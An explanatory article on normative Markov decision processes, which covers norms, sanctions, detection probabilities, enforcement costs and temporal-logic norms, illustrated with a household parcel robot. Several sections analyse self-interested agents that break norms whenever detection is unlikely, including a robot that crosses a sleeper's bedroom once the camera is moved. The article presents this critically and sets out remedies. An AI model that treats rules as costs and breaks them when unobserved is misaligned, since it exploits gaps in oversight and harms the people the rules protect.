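# Normative Markov decision processes and earlier methods for teaching robots to follow human norms

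## Norms, Markov decision processes and why they were combined

A normative Markov decision process (normative MDP) is a model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty that includes an explicit set of norms, which are statements that oblige, forbid or permit an agent to do something in stated circumstances. A robot or software agent can use the model to plan a task and, in the same calculation, work out what it would lose by complying with a norm and what it would lose by breaking it. The idea comes from research on multi-agent systems, in which independent programs interact under shared rules. Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski (2010) sketched an early version in a two-page paper, *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents*. Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2012) gave the model its present name in *Using Normative Markov Decision Processes for Evaluating Electronic Contracts*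 and applied it to contracts in a simulated market for aircraft engine parts. Work on robots followed, including *A Computational Framework for Integrating Task Planning and Norm Aware Reasoning* by Krishnamoorthy, Luo and colleagues, which was aimed at household robots and self-driving cars.

### Markov decision processes

Guerra-Hernández (2024), in *Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation*, describes the Markov decision process (MDP) as a classical formalisation of sequential decision making, in which an action affects both the immediate reward and later situations. An ordinary MDP has five components, none of which is a norm: a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. The reward function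 assigns a number to each such step. The discount factor, γ, is between 0 and 1 and sets how much a reward shrinks for each step it lies in the future. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action.

Take a household robot that has to deliver a parcel. It earns 20 on delivery and pays 1 for every step. The way through a bedroom takes 4 steps and the way round takes 8. A norm prohibits entering the bedroom while someone sleeps. Leave the norm aside for the moment, and suppose that every move succeeds and that γ is 1, which is harmless here because the task ends on delivery. The way through the bedroom is then worth 20 − 4 = 16 and the way round 20 − 8 = 12, so the robot goes through the bedroom. (A smaller γ would change both figures but, short of zero, not their order.)

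What the robot needs in general is a policy, a rule that gives its action in each state, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Anyone can compare two routes by hand. With many rooms, and moves that sometimes fail, the possible courses multiply and a program has to do the work, often by value iteration. This method assigns every state a provisional value, typically zero, and then sweeps through the states repeatedly. For each state it looks one step ahead. It takes each action in turn, adds the reward to the discounted provisional value of the state the action leads to, averages over the possible outcomes by their probability, and keeps the best result. In symbols, close to those of Krishnamoorthy and colleagues:

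$$V_{k+1}(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V_k(s')\big]$$

Here $V_k(s)$ is the value of state $s$ after $k$ sweeps, $a$ is an action, $s'$ is a possible next state, $P$ is the transition probability and $R$ is the reward. Once the values stop changing, the optimal policy is to take the action that produced the maximum in each state.

In the parcel example, the first sweep gives a value of 19 to a position one step short of delivery, and the second gives 18 to the position before that. The effect of the 20 spreads back one step per sweep, so on the fourth sweep the starting point gets a value of 16 from the route through the bedroom. On the eighth sweep, the way round gives 12 (if the robot does not turn back once it has set out), which is lower, so the starting point's value stays at 16.

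All this assumes that the agent has $P$ and $R$, which let it plan, meaning compute its whole policy before it moves. Without them, it can find a policy by reinforcement learning, in which it acts, observes the rewards and adjusts. Planning and reinforcement learning start from the same mathematics, and papers on both use the words "norm" and "MDP", so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

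The founding normative MDP papers are about planning. The agent that Fagundes and colleagues described in 2010 starts with a complete MDP written without regard to norms. It edits copies of that model to account for the norms, then computes a policy from the result without trial and error. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues also assume known transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) instead aims to influence an agent's learning through reasoning about norms. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) combines learning and planning. Its agents have to infer which norms hold, but they plan with a model of their environment that the paper assumes to be reasonably accurate.

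A planner can calculate the penalty for a violation without committing one, whereas a learner that has only rewards to go on may have to enter the bedroom, perhaps many times, to learn that it should not. However, the quality of the planner's answer depends on the model it was given.

### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

An obligation requires the agent to do something or bring something about, a prohibition requires it to refrain, and a permission allows it to go ahead. Norms are usually conditional. The 2022 paper on provable compliance uses O(p|q) for "p is obligatory when q", F(p|q) for "p is forbidden when q" and P(p|q) for "p is permitted when q". Krishnamoorthy and colleagues instead use P for prohibitions and F for permissions.

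An agent needs no permission for what no norm forbids. In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues leave permissions out because they do not constrain behaviour, and the 2010 model of Fagundes and colleagues includes only obligations and prohibitions. But a permission can also serve as an exception to a prohibition. For example, a second household norm could permit the robot to enter the bedroom when the smoke alarm sounds, which would suspend the prohibition in that one case. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* uses what it terms strong permissions in this way. It also separates obligations, prohibitions and permissions from constitutive norms, which define what counts as what, such as whether a person dozing over a book counts as asleep. Somebody has to decide that before the robot can apply the bedroom norm.

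Obligations and prohibitions work differently over time. *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) gives an obligation a condition, a state to bring about, a deadline and a sanction for failing. For example, a reviewer who has accepted a conference paper must return the review before the notification phase starts or be blacklisted. The sanction for missing an obligation applies once, when the deadline passes, while a prohibition brings a sanction every time the agent breaks it. The planner in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems* treats the two differently for a related reason. Its ordinary planning mode takes prohibitions into account but ignores the later consequences of obligations that may yet come into force, so the agent has a separate mode for obligations and works through them in the order in which their conditions arose.

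A norm is activated when it comes into force. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues count a norm as activated when its activation condition matches the current state, and they give it a separate deactivation condition. The robot stores the bedroom norm all day, but the norm is active only while someone sleeps. If the model's states include only the robot's position, the robot cannot tell an occupied bedroom from an empty one, and no policy over those states can apply the norm only while someone sleeps.

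A norm conflict arises when the agent cannot satisfy all the norms that apply. Suppose another norm obliges the robot to bring medicine to the bedside at ten in the evening, and the patient has fallen asleep by then. Whatever the robot does, it breaks one of the two norms. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues use a separate term, action-norm conflict, for the simpler case in which a planned action contradicts an active norm, which the robot can often avoid by choosing another action. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) points out that a norm conflict in formal logic can lead to "normative explosion", the conclusion that everything is obligatory. A planning agent needs a less brittle approach, such as priorities or weights that determine which norm to break.

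### Regimentation and enforcement

Whoever sets up a system of norms can make violations impossible, which is called regimentation, or allow violations and respond to them, which is called enforcement. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2006) explain the difference with chess in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*. A chess program accepts only legal moves, so a player cannot move a rook like a bishop. On a physical board the player can, and a referee has to notice the move and order it reversed. The rules are the same in both settings, but the physical game is richer. A player may make an illegal move to distract the opponent, or may earn some trust by not cheating.

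Regimentation guarantees compliance, but Grossi and colleagues give two reasons for sometimes preferring enforcement. First, regimenting an activity can make it unbearably slow. A postal service could rule out damaged deliveries by having the carrier wait while each addressee unpacks and inspects the parcel, but nobody would want to use it. Second, violations can be useful to the society as a whole. They also argue that a norm nobody can break is, for the agent, a fact about the world. In practice, they expect designers to regiment a small number of norms and enforce the rest.

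For the parcel robot, regimentation could be a bedroom door that locks whenever someone lies down. In an MDP, regimentation deletes the action "enter the bedroom" from the states in which someone is asleep, so the robot has to go around the bedroom. Enforcement keeps the action available but changes its consequences.

The founding normative MDP work uses enforcement, but with some regimentation. The 2010 agent first selects the norms it is prepared to consider breaking. It is self-interested, and breaks one of these norms when the expected reward from doing so exceeds the expected reward from complying. It regiments itself to follow all the other norms by removing prohibited actions from its own model and, where a norm obliges an action, removing every alternative.

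The two groups also differ over how reliable enforcement is. Grossi and colleagues argued that a designer of electronic institutions would program the enforcing agents to be reliable, and would not accept norms whose violation triggered no reaction. Under those conditions an agent breaks a norm only when the gain outweighs a sanction that is certain to follow. In the model of Fagundes and colleagues, a violation has some probability of going unnoticed, and a high degree of impunity encourages agents to deviate. This fits a household better than perfect enforcement does, but it also makes the model depend on monitoring. *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms* stresses that sanctions can motivate agents only if somebody can observe their actions and recognise which of them are violations.

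### What each approach lacked

Reasoning about norms was well established by 2010, mostly in belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. A BDI agent has beliefs about the world, goals and usually a library of plans. It chooses a plan that suits a goal and the current circumstances, then commits to carrying it out. Panagiotidi (2014), in *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents*, surveys many ways of adding norms to such agents. In the simplest, the programmer hard-codes the norms as restrictions or goals. The resulting agent is small and fast, and does not need to represent them as norms. An agent with explicit norms has more to compute, but it can recognise situations in which breaking a norm is more beneficial than following it.

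By 2012, the explicit approach had produced N-2APL, a programming language by Alechina and colleagues whose agents schedule their plans around goals, deadlines and sanctions. An agent will knowingly accept a sanction to save a more important goal. But it compares goals and sanctions only by rank, so one of higher priority outweighs any number of lower ones, and every plan must take a fixed time that the programmer knows in advance. Under N-2APL, the parcel robot would rank the delivery against the sanction for waking a sleeper, and whether the way round took 8 steps or 80 would matter only if a deadline was near. Alechina and colleagues justify this restriction by showing that the agent's deliberation becomes intractable without it.

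Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2012), in *Representing and Evaluating Electronic Contracts with Normative Markov Decision Processes*, complain that BDI research had concentrated on whether agents could reason about norms at all and had neglected to measure how well they then performed, especially under uncertainty. That is broadly fair, although Criado, Argente and colleagues did tackle uncertainty within the BDI tradition in *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*. According to Panagiotidi, that group's papers of 2010 attached degrees of certainty to beliefs, desires and intentions, but dealt mainly with whether an agent adopts a norm and much less with how it should fulfil it. She also doubts that a designer could estimate all the numbers their approach requires. Another system in her survey, by Oh and colleagues in 2011, assisted a human user by forecasting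 the user's likely violations from probabilities and planning remedies in advance, but it did not look for an optimal plan.

BDI platforms had another gap, which seems to persist. To avoid a prohibited condition, rather than a prohibited action, an agent has to look ahead and determine before it starts whether a plan will end in the forbidden state. Winikoff and colleagues note that BDI platforms do not provide this look-ahead. They instead prohibit the action that leads to the condition, so "do not be on the train without a ticket" becomes "do not board without a ticket". They concede that the two are not equivalent in theory. An MDP planner has look-ahead built in, because the value of every state already includes what may follow from it.

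MDPs could measure the expected results of a robot's actions, but they did not represent norms explicitly. A designer can lower the reward for entering the bedroom, and the robot will then tend to avoid it. But nobody can tell from the number alone whether it reflects a sleeping person, a thick carpet that drains the battery, or both. Nor can anyone tell from the resulting policy which norm an action breaks or how likely a violation is. If the household drops the rule, the designer has to remember which part of which number to remove. The normative MDP of 2012 keeps the norms as a separate component of the model. Fagundes and colleagues could therefore specify an algorithm that identifies which states violate which norms, and a way to calculate the risk of violation under a given policy.

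Combining norms with MDPs puts every consideration on one scale. Travelling without a ticket, for example, saves the fare but risks a fine, and both are easy to put into numbers. Winikoff and colleagues object that people do not usually make such a simple comparison, because they also care about being a good citizen or not having to fear the embarrassment of getting caught. Their agents keep these considerations separate and choose by stated preferences among them. To account for the same considerations, a normative MDP has to assign each one a number in the reward or the sanction.

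## How a normative Markov decision process represents norms and sanctions

The earliest version of the model has sanctions but no fines. In the 2010 paper by Fagundes and colleagues, a norm has five entries: a modality (prohibition or obligation), the agent it addresses, an action, a state and a reaction. For the parcel robot, these would be a prohibition, the robot, entering the bedroom, standing at the bedroom door while someone sleeps, and the household's response. The reaction consists of two tables. One lists the actions the agent can still perform in each state, and the other gives new transition probabilities. An agent caught breaking a norm therefore loses options or finds that its actions work less reliably, and it loses reward only as a result of these changes.

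### Linking copies of the original MDP

For each norm that it is prepared to consider breaking, the agent copies its whole original MDP and edits the copy to show how the world would work after the reaction. Every state then has one counterpart in each copy. Next, the agent joins the original and the copies into a single MDP by redirecting some of the transitions. Suppose that action $a$ in state $s_0$ breaks norm $i$, that someone detects such a violation with probability $P_i$, and that $T(s_0,a,s_k)$ is the original probability of ending up in state $s_k$. In the joined model, the action leads to

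- $s_k$ in the original MDP with probability $(1-P_i)\,T(s_0,a,s_k)$, and
- the counterpart of $s_k$ in the copy for norm $i$ with probability $P_i\,T(s_0,a,s_k)$.

The two probabilities add up to $T(s_0,a,s_k)$, so the robot gets through the door as often as before, and only the conditions it faces afterwards differ. The joined model is an ordinary MDP, so value iteration can solve it, and the robot needs no separate procedure for deciding whether to comply. It breaks the norm if the optimal policy contains the violating action.

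A reaction can deter the parcel robot even without a fine. Going through the bedroom takes 4 steps and is worth 16, while going round is worth 12. Suppose the robot enters the bedroom on its second step, and a sleeper who notices switches it to a restricted mode in which each move succeeds only one time in five. The last two steps then take ten attempts on average, so the trip is worth 20 − 2 − 10 = 8. With detection probability $P$, the bedroom route is worth 16 − 8$P$ on average, so going round is better when $P$ is above 0.5.

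This design has two weaknesses. First, each norm covers one action in one state, so a bedroom with two doors needs two norms, and an agent that considers breaking both needs two copies of the entire MDP. (A later section covers the growth of the state space.) Second, each copy represents the reaction to breaking only one norm. If the household catches the robot breaking a second norm while it is still in restricted mode for the first, no copy describes its situation. The two-page paper does not discuss this case and reports no experiments.

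### From forbidden actions to forbidden states

Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2012) redefined a norm to refer to a set of states that the agent must be in or must avoid. A sanction consists of a penalty and a forced change of state. According to a position paper by Fagundes and colleagues from the same year, the penalty punishes the offender by lowering its utility. The forced change moves the offender out of the violating state and into one where it obeys the norm, can do less, or both. In their simulated market, an engine manufacturer that deals with airlines and parts suppliers computes a policy under the norms in a set of contracts before it signs them. It uses that policy to work out what the contracts are worth and how likely it is to break them.

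The full definition appears in a later paper by Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi, *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement* (2014). A state is a complete list of values for a set of features, such as the robot's position and whether anyone is asleep. With $S$ as the set of all states, a norm is

$$q=\langle \delta, X, E, \sigma\rangle,\qquad E\subseteq X\subseteq S,\qquad \sigma=\langle \rho,\varphi\rangle$$

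Here $\delta$ is the modality, $X$ is the context (the states in which the norm applies), $E$ is the set of target states, which the norm obliges or prohibits, and $\sigma$ is the sanction. The function $\rho$ gives the penalty for a violation in each state, and $\varphi$ gives the state into which the enforcer then moves the agent. The states that violate the norm are

$$S_q^{\text{viol}}=\begin{cases}E & \text{if } \delta \text{ is a prohibition}\\ X\setminus E & \text{if } \delta \text{ is an obligation}\end{cases}$$

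For the bedroom norm, $X$ contains every state in which someone is asleep, and $E$ contains those in which the robot is also in the bedroom. Because the norm is a prohibition, the violating states are exactly those in $E$. An obligation for the robot to keep its lights dimmed while someone sleeps has the same context $X$, but $E$ now contains the states in which someone is asleep and the lights are dim. The violating states are those in $X$ but not in $E$, where someone is asleep and the lights are bright. When everyone is awake, the robot is outside the context, and the obligation doesn't restrict how bright its lights can be.

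Under this rule, prohibiting the states in $E$ is equivalent to obliging the agent to be in the rest of $X$. For example, the robot breaks "do not be in the bedroom while someone sleeps" in the same states as "be somewhere other than the bedroom while someone sleeps". The modality makes norms easier to write and read but does not let the model express more. Obligations in N-2APL have deadlines and one-off sanctions, whereas an obligation under the 2014 definition applies in every state of its context, at every step. The 2014 definition can represent a reviewer's duty to return a report before a deadline only if the state includes both the date and whether the report has been returned.

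Applying norms to states instead of actions also solves the problem of the two doors, because one norm covers the bedroom however the robot gets in. If a move fails and the robot accidentally rolls through an open door, it is in a violating state even though it never chose the forbidden action. This standard is stricter than the 2010 one and closer to what the person sleeping in the room cares about.

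The same researchers did not always use the same definition. *Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information* (Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes, 2014) defines a normative MDP as a tuple of states, actions, a transition function, a reward function, norms and a detection function, with no discount factor. In place of the sets $X$ and $E$, each norm has an activation condition and a normative condition, both written as logical formulas. Each norm also names the roles it applies to, so one norm can bind delivery robots and another cleaning robots. The rule for violations is equivalent, but the sanction is a penalty with no forced change of state, and the detection probability depends only on the norm. In the version with $X$ and $E$, the detection probability can also vary by state, which lets a designer represent a camera that covers one half of the bedroom.

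### The break-even detection probability

An enforcer checks the state that the agent has reached. If the state violates one norm $q$, the enforcer notices with probability $D(q,s)$, collects the penalty and moves the agent. Let $W(s)$ be the value of carrying on from state $s$, and count the penalty as a positive amount. The value of arriving in $s$ is then

$$U(s)=\big(1-D(q,s)\big)\,W(s)+D(q,s)\,\big[W(\varphi(s))-\rho(s)\big]$$

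Suppose the household gives the robot a penalty of 10 each time somebody notices it crossing the bedroom, but lets it carry on. Crossing is worth 16 if nobody notices and 6 if somebody does, so its average value is 16 − 10$p$, where $p$ is the probability of detection. Going around is always worth 12. The self-interested robot therefore crosses the bedroom when 16 − 10$p$ > 12, that is, when $p$ is below 0.4.

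This number follows from a general rule that a violation is worthwhile when the detection probability is lower than the gain from going undetected divided by the loss on detection. For the parcel robot, the gain is always 16 − 12 = 4, while the loss depends on the sanction. If the household imposes no penalty but carries the robot back to its starting point, the loss is 6. The robot's position in the bedroom was worth 18, because it was two steps from a reward of 20, but back at the start it has only the way round, worth 12. If the household also imposes the penalty, the loss is 16.

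| Response to a detected crossing | Loss to the robot | Crossing pays below |
|---|---|---|
| Robot sent back to the start | 6 | 0.67 |
| Restricted mode (2010 version) | 8 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 10 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Penalty of 10 and sent back | 16 | 0.25 |

A loss of less than 4 would not stop the robot even if it knew that somebody would see every violation. In theory, enforcers can get the same deterrence from heavier sanctions or closer monitoring. The section on weighing norms discusses how large a penalty should be. The rule also assumes that the agent cares only about average reward. A robot that prefers a certain 12 to a gamble between 16 and 6 with a higher average would need a different objective, and the normative MDP papers here all use expected reward.

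Because the norm refers to states, the designer must also decide how often a violation counts. The calculation above assumes that the robot spends one step in the bedroom. If the robot spends two steps there, with an independent check by the household at each step and a penalty of 10 per detection, the expected penalty is 20$p$ and the break-even probability falls to 0.2. A wide bedroom would therefore deter the robot more than a narrow one, which the household may not intend.

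### Norm-compliant and self-interested agents

The robot described so far is self-interested. In *Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes*, Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2016) also consider an agent that complies with norms. They represent norms as penalties attached to states and as conditions on which states the agent can reach. They use both types of agent to measure how much worse off an agent is for following the norms and how much more complex the norms make its reasoning. They illustrate the framework in a simulated environment, where they vary the penalties and the chances of detection.

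In the parcel robot example, the norm-compliant robot always goes round and earns 12. With no enforcement, the self-interested robot crosses and earns 16, which is 4 more. At a detection probability of 0.2, it still crosses but earns only 14 on average, which reduces the difference to 2. From 0.4 upwards, both robots take the same route and earn the same reward. The reward a robot gives up by complying with a norm therefore depends on how well others enforce it, as well as on the norm and the task.

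The two robots' average reward does not show how often they break the norm. When the probability of a sanction is 0.2, the self-interested robot violates the norm on every trip but is sanctioned on only one trip in five. The norm-compliant robot may also violate the norm by accident. Suppose the way round passes the open bedroom door on two steps, and the robot slips inside with probability 0.01 each time. Its risk of an accidental violation is then about 2% per trip. Sanctions cannot reduce this risk, so a household that finds it unacceptable would need to close the door or give the robot another route.

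### When the agent misjudges the chance of detection

A robot can only use the break-even rule if it knows the detection probability, which a household is unlikely to specify. If the penalty is 10 and the robot believes the probability is 0.3 when it is really 0.6, it crosses, expecting 13 on average, and gets 10. It can notice this error because it is fined more often than it expected. If it believes the probability is 0.6 when it is really 0.1, it goes round and gets the 12 it expected. Crossing would have earned it 15 on average, but it can't learn this without crossing.

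Meneguzzi and colleagues noticed this asymmetry and illustrated it with the Parking World, a five-by-five grid. An agent travels from one corner to the opposite corner, earning 1 on arrival and losing 0.04 for each ordinary cell it visits. A norm prohibits stopping in the central cell. Stopping there brings a penalty of 1 if the enforcer detects it and a reward of 0.5 if not. Eleven agents each learned a policy under a different detection probability, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the researchers then put them all in a world where the probability was 0.5. The five agents that had learned under laxer enforcement received less than their expected reward, while the five that had learned under stricter enforcement received the reward expected.

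The payoffs that Meneguzzi and colleagues give do not support their claim that this last group could have earned more by parking illegally. At a detection probability of 0.5, a stop in the central cell is worth 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.25 on average, and it becomes profitable only when the probability is below one third. The overcautious agents were right to drive on, though for the wrong reason. With a true probability of 0.1, however, they would have missed a gain without ever finding out, so the general point still holds.

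Meneguzzi and colleagues propose that an enforcer exploit this by watching agents closely when they first arrive, while they are still learning fast, and relaxing once their estimates have settled. The agents then go on behaving as if enforcement were strict, and the enforcer saves money. This works only if the agents never test their beliefs again. In Li, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), *Reinforcement learning of normative monitoring intensities*, the agents start with no knowledge of either the detection probability or the effects of their own actions. They learn both by trial and error, so they have to commit violations to find out the consequences. They find violations rewarding when enforcement is lax and gradually less attractive as it increases.

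### What detection costs the enforcer

Detecting norm violations usually takes resources. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018) point out that a separate component that monitors every agent's actions can add significant overhead in a large system. Fagundes and colleagues (2014) had already included this overhead in their model and examined how much monitoring an enforcer should do.

The simulation consists of lanes divided into cells, with gateways through which agents enter and leave. Each agent gets a random origin and destination and moves one cell at a time. A move succeeds with probability 0.99, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. Agents know their own position but not other agents' positions, so they can get in each other's way. Eight obligations, one per lane, prescribe the direction of travel to keep traffic in order. When the enforcer detects an agent going the wrong way,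 it fines the agent and turns it round, so the sanction uses both the penalty and the forced transition. The agents are selfish, and they know the norms and the probability of detection.

The paper gives the fine as 0.1 reward units in its prose but 1.0 in its formal template for the norms. Readers therefore can't calculate the detection probability at which driving the wrong way stopped being worthwhile, though they can for the parcel robot.

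Each simulation ran for a million time steps, with a detection probability between 0.01 and 0.13 that was the same for every norm and state. The enforcer collected fines and paid a fixed 0.05 reward units for each sanction it carried out, plus a monitoring cost that Fagundes and colleagues assumed to grow exponentially with the detection probability and the number of agents. With ten agents in the lanes, the enforcer's profit peaked at a detection probability of 0.03 and stayed positive up to about 0.09.

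Fagundes and colleagues warn against simply choosing a detection probability of 0.03, because self-interested agents may then ignore the directions so often that the norms no longer coordinate anything. The problem arises because the enforcer depends on fines. If every agent complied, it would have monitoring costs and no income. Their stated aim was a level of enforcement that pays for itself and also keeps coordination problems below an acceptable maximum. The simulation shows that the most profitable level can be very low under one set of assumed costs. However, it doesn't show how well agents would coordinate at that level, because the published results cover cost, income and profit but don't count blocked or colliding agents at each detection probability.

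### Predicting somebody else's violations

An agent can also reason about violations by others. *Prognostic normative reasoning in coalition planning* (Oh, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2011) describes a software assistant for people who plan under unfamiliar rules and are under too much pressure to keep track of them. In its example, aid organisations transport relief supplies during a peacekeeping operation. An intelligence message reports that areas 3, 16 and 21 are unsafe, and a norm obliges any aid organisation in those areas to have an armed escort.

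The assistant first has to guess where the user is heading. It represents the user's planning problem as an MDP and assumes that people choose actions to maximise their long-term reward. For each goal $g$ that the user might have, it computes a policy $\pi_g(s,a)$, which gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. After observing a series of states and actions $O_t$, it updates its beliefs about the goal with Bayes' rule. The transition probabilities are the same for every goal and cancel out, leaving

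$$p(g\mid O_t)\;\propto\; p(g)\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi_g(s_i,a_i)$$

For example, suppose two destinations are equally likely at first, and people turn north 90% of the time when heading for the first and 30% of the time when heading for the second. If the user turns north, the probability of the first destination rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. The assistant then samples the user's likely next actions and their outcomes. It repeats this from each outcome to build a tree of possible futures, and prunes the improbable branches. In Oh and colleagues' example, the user has a 0.8 probability of being in area 16 at the next step and a 0.17 probability of being in area 15.

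The assistant considers norms only after this, checking each one against every predicted state. Each norm has a modality, a context condition and a normative condition. An obligation is violated in any state where the context condition holds and the normative condition does not, as in the rule for violating states above. For example, if the user is likely to be in area 16 and nobody has arranged an escort, the assistant detects the violation before it happens. It then searches for the nearest state that complies with all the norms, meaning the one that changes the fewest variables, and it changes only variables it can influence. Here it can try to get the escort status to "granted", which complies fully. If that fails, it can alert the user that she needs an escort. Oh and colleagues treat the alert as a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies when a violation is about to happen or has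 already happened, and give it a lower level of compliance. The assistant's planner receives both states as goals and works out the steps to reach them.

The norms are therefore not part of the MDP and do not change the user's rewards or transitions. The system also has no sanctions or detection probabilities. This makes sense for an assistant that has nothing to gain from a violation, but it means the assistant forecasts the user's actions as if she planned without regard to the norms. Early in her journey, a user who intends to stay out of area 16 because of the escort rule could look as if she were heading there. The two-page paper reports no trials with users. *Prognostic normative reasoning* (Oh, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2013) gives a fuller account of the assistant's architecture and discusses practical applications.

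The search for compliant states also stops after finding a set number of them and does not compare their expected rewards. Unlike a normative MDP, the assistant does not guarantee an optimal policy, but it can handle a norm that arrives in a message halfway through the operation, because a new norm changes the checks but not the model of the user.

### Compliance from fear of sanctions

Suppose the household's camera gives a detection probability of 0.5, and the parcel robot, facing a penalty of 10, goes around the bedroom. If the household then moves the camera to the kitchen and the probability drops to 0.3, the robot goes through the bedroom every night, even though the person there sleeps as lightly as before. One may fairly object that the robot never adopted the norm, because it was responding to the camera and not to the sleeper.

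This objection correctly describes the self-interested agent. It matters most in places where nobody is watching the robots, which is where they would be most useful. It is also stronger for agents that learn the detection probability from experience, because they will keep finding out when supervision has lapsed.

However, the detection probability in the robot's model doesn't have to match the one in the household. A designer can set it to 1, which applies the penalty of 10 to every crossing, whether or not anyone notices. Crossing is then worth 6 and the way round 12, so the robot goes round even if the camera is in the kitchen or there is no camera at all. The human counterpart is self-enforcement, which *Norms-Adaptable Agents for Open Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes from enforcement by third parties. In self-enforcement, an agent punishes itself for a violation, for example because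 it has internalised the norm. A penalty applied with certainty has the same effect on behaviour, but doesn't require the robot to feel guilt.

Punishment that is certain removes the robot's incentive to hide violations, but the robot would still trade the norm against the task. If a blocked corridor lengthened the way round to 15 steps, that route would be worth 5, and the robot would cross the bedroom instead, which is worth 6 even after the penalty of 10. This is reasonable if 10 is a fair measure of the harm in waking the sleeper, but not if someone picked it because it worked on an ordinary day. A reinforcement learning technique has the same difficulty in practice. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, train agents to minimise penalties for norm violations. According to an article on AIhub, the approach guarantees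 that violations carry penalties, but designers have to tune the rewards by trial and error, and an optimal policy is not guaranteed to minimise violations.

If the household does not want the robot to break the norm for any gain, the designer can regiment the norm by deleting the forbidden action, as the 2010 agent does with norms it will not consider breaking. The robot then cannot choose to enter, however long the way round becomes. It also cannot enter in an emergency unless the designer has foreseen the emergency and written an exception. Deleting the action does not prevent accidental violations, so a robot that slips on a wet floor can still end up beside the bed.

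Both replies work because one designer controls the robot's model. They are much weaker in the market for engine parts, where each company builds its own agent and no one can make a competitor penalize itself for undetected violations. Detection and sanctions are the only protection in that market, and the self-interested agent is useful for predicting what the other side will do once it has signed. A household robot doesn't need to look for profitable breaches as a company might, and its designer has no good reason to give it the true detection probability. Anyone who believes that adopting a norm means caring about the sleeper will still be dissatisfied, because a penalty of 10 and a deleted action both keep the robot out of the bedroom without representing why it should stay out.

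## Norms that depend on what happened earlier

A household can check the bedroom norm against a single state, because that state shows whether the robot is in the room with a sleeper. Many ordinary norms require more information than one state holds. Suppose the household now allows the parcel robot through the bedroom at any hour, provided that it knocks before entering. Once the robot is in the bedroom, its position and the sleeper's condition do not show whether it knocked.

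The robot has a similar problem at the door. Suppose a knock takes two steps. The robot raises its arm and knocks, then lowers its arm, which returns it to the same physical state as before the knock. If its policy gives "enter" as the action for that state, the robot goes in without knocking, and if the action is "knock", it keeps knocking forever. Choosing at random is hardly better. A robot that knocks with probability 0.9 whenever it is at the door, and otherwise goes in, still enters without knocking on one trip in ten and averages nine knocks per trip.

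A penalty cannot fix this as long as the states stay the same. The reward for a step depends on the state before it, the action and the state after it, and at the moment of entry all three are identical whether or not the robot has knocked. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, give this as one of their reasons for not representing norms as reward functions. The usual remedy is state-space augmentation, which means adding variables to the state until the best action again depends only on the current state. Here a single yes-or-no variable, "has knocked", would be enough. A programmer can add it by hand, but has to work out what to record and when to reset it for every further norm. If the programmer writes each norm as a logical formula, software can work this out.

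### The knocking norm in linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which goes back to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli, adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false logic. A formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of steps. To connect formulas to an MDP, the designer labels each state with the basic propositions that are true in it, such as "someone is asleep". Besides "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), LTL has four operators:

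- X*p*: *p* is true at the next step.
- F*p*: *p* is true now or at some later step.
- G*p*: *p* is true now and at every later step.
- *p* U *q*: *p* stays true until *q* becomes true, and *q* does become true.

The original bedroom norm is G(*asleep* → ¬*in*), where *in* means that the robot is in the bedroom. For the new norm, let *knock* be true in the brief state in which the robot is knocking. An obvious first attempt is

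$$\neg in \;\, \mathsf{U} \;\, knock$$

or "stay out until you have knocked". This is wrong, because U requires the knock to happen eventually. A robot that took the way round and never went near the bedroom would break the norm, so it would have to make a detour to knock on a door it had no intention of opening. The household wants to allow for that case:

$$(\neg in \;\, \mathsf{U} \;\, knock)\;\lor\;\mathsf{G}\,\neg in$$

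The robot now either stays out until it has knocked or stays out for good.

### A three-state automaton

Free software can convert any LTL formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton. This is a device with a finite number of states that takes in the labels of each step and moves to a next state, which the labels determine completely. For the knocking norm, three states are enough. The automaton starts in "not knocked" and moves as follows:

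| Automaton state | Robot knocks | Robot is in the bedroom | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not knocked | Knocked | Violated | Not knocked |
| Knocked | Knocked | Knocked | Knocked |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

In addition to the table, a Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of sets of states, Fin and Inf, which determine which infinite sequences satisfy the formula. A sequence satisfies it if, for at least one pair, the automaton visits the states in Fin only finitely many times and visits some state in Inf infinitely often. For the knocking norm, Fin contains "violated" and Inf contains the other two states. The faulty formula has the same table, but its Inf contains only "knocked", so a robot that never knocks does not satisfy it, even if the robot never enters.

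*Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019), which covers norms requiring one behaviour before another, uses a similar division. It classes a robot's trajectory as fulfilling a norm, violating it or neutral, and notes that the status often stays neutral for long stretches when the norm is about time. An agent learning such a norm can get feedback as soon as the status changes.

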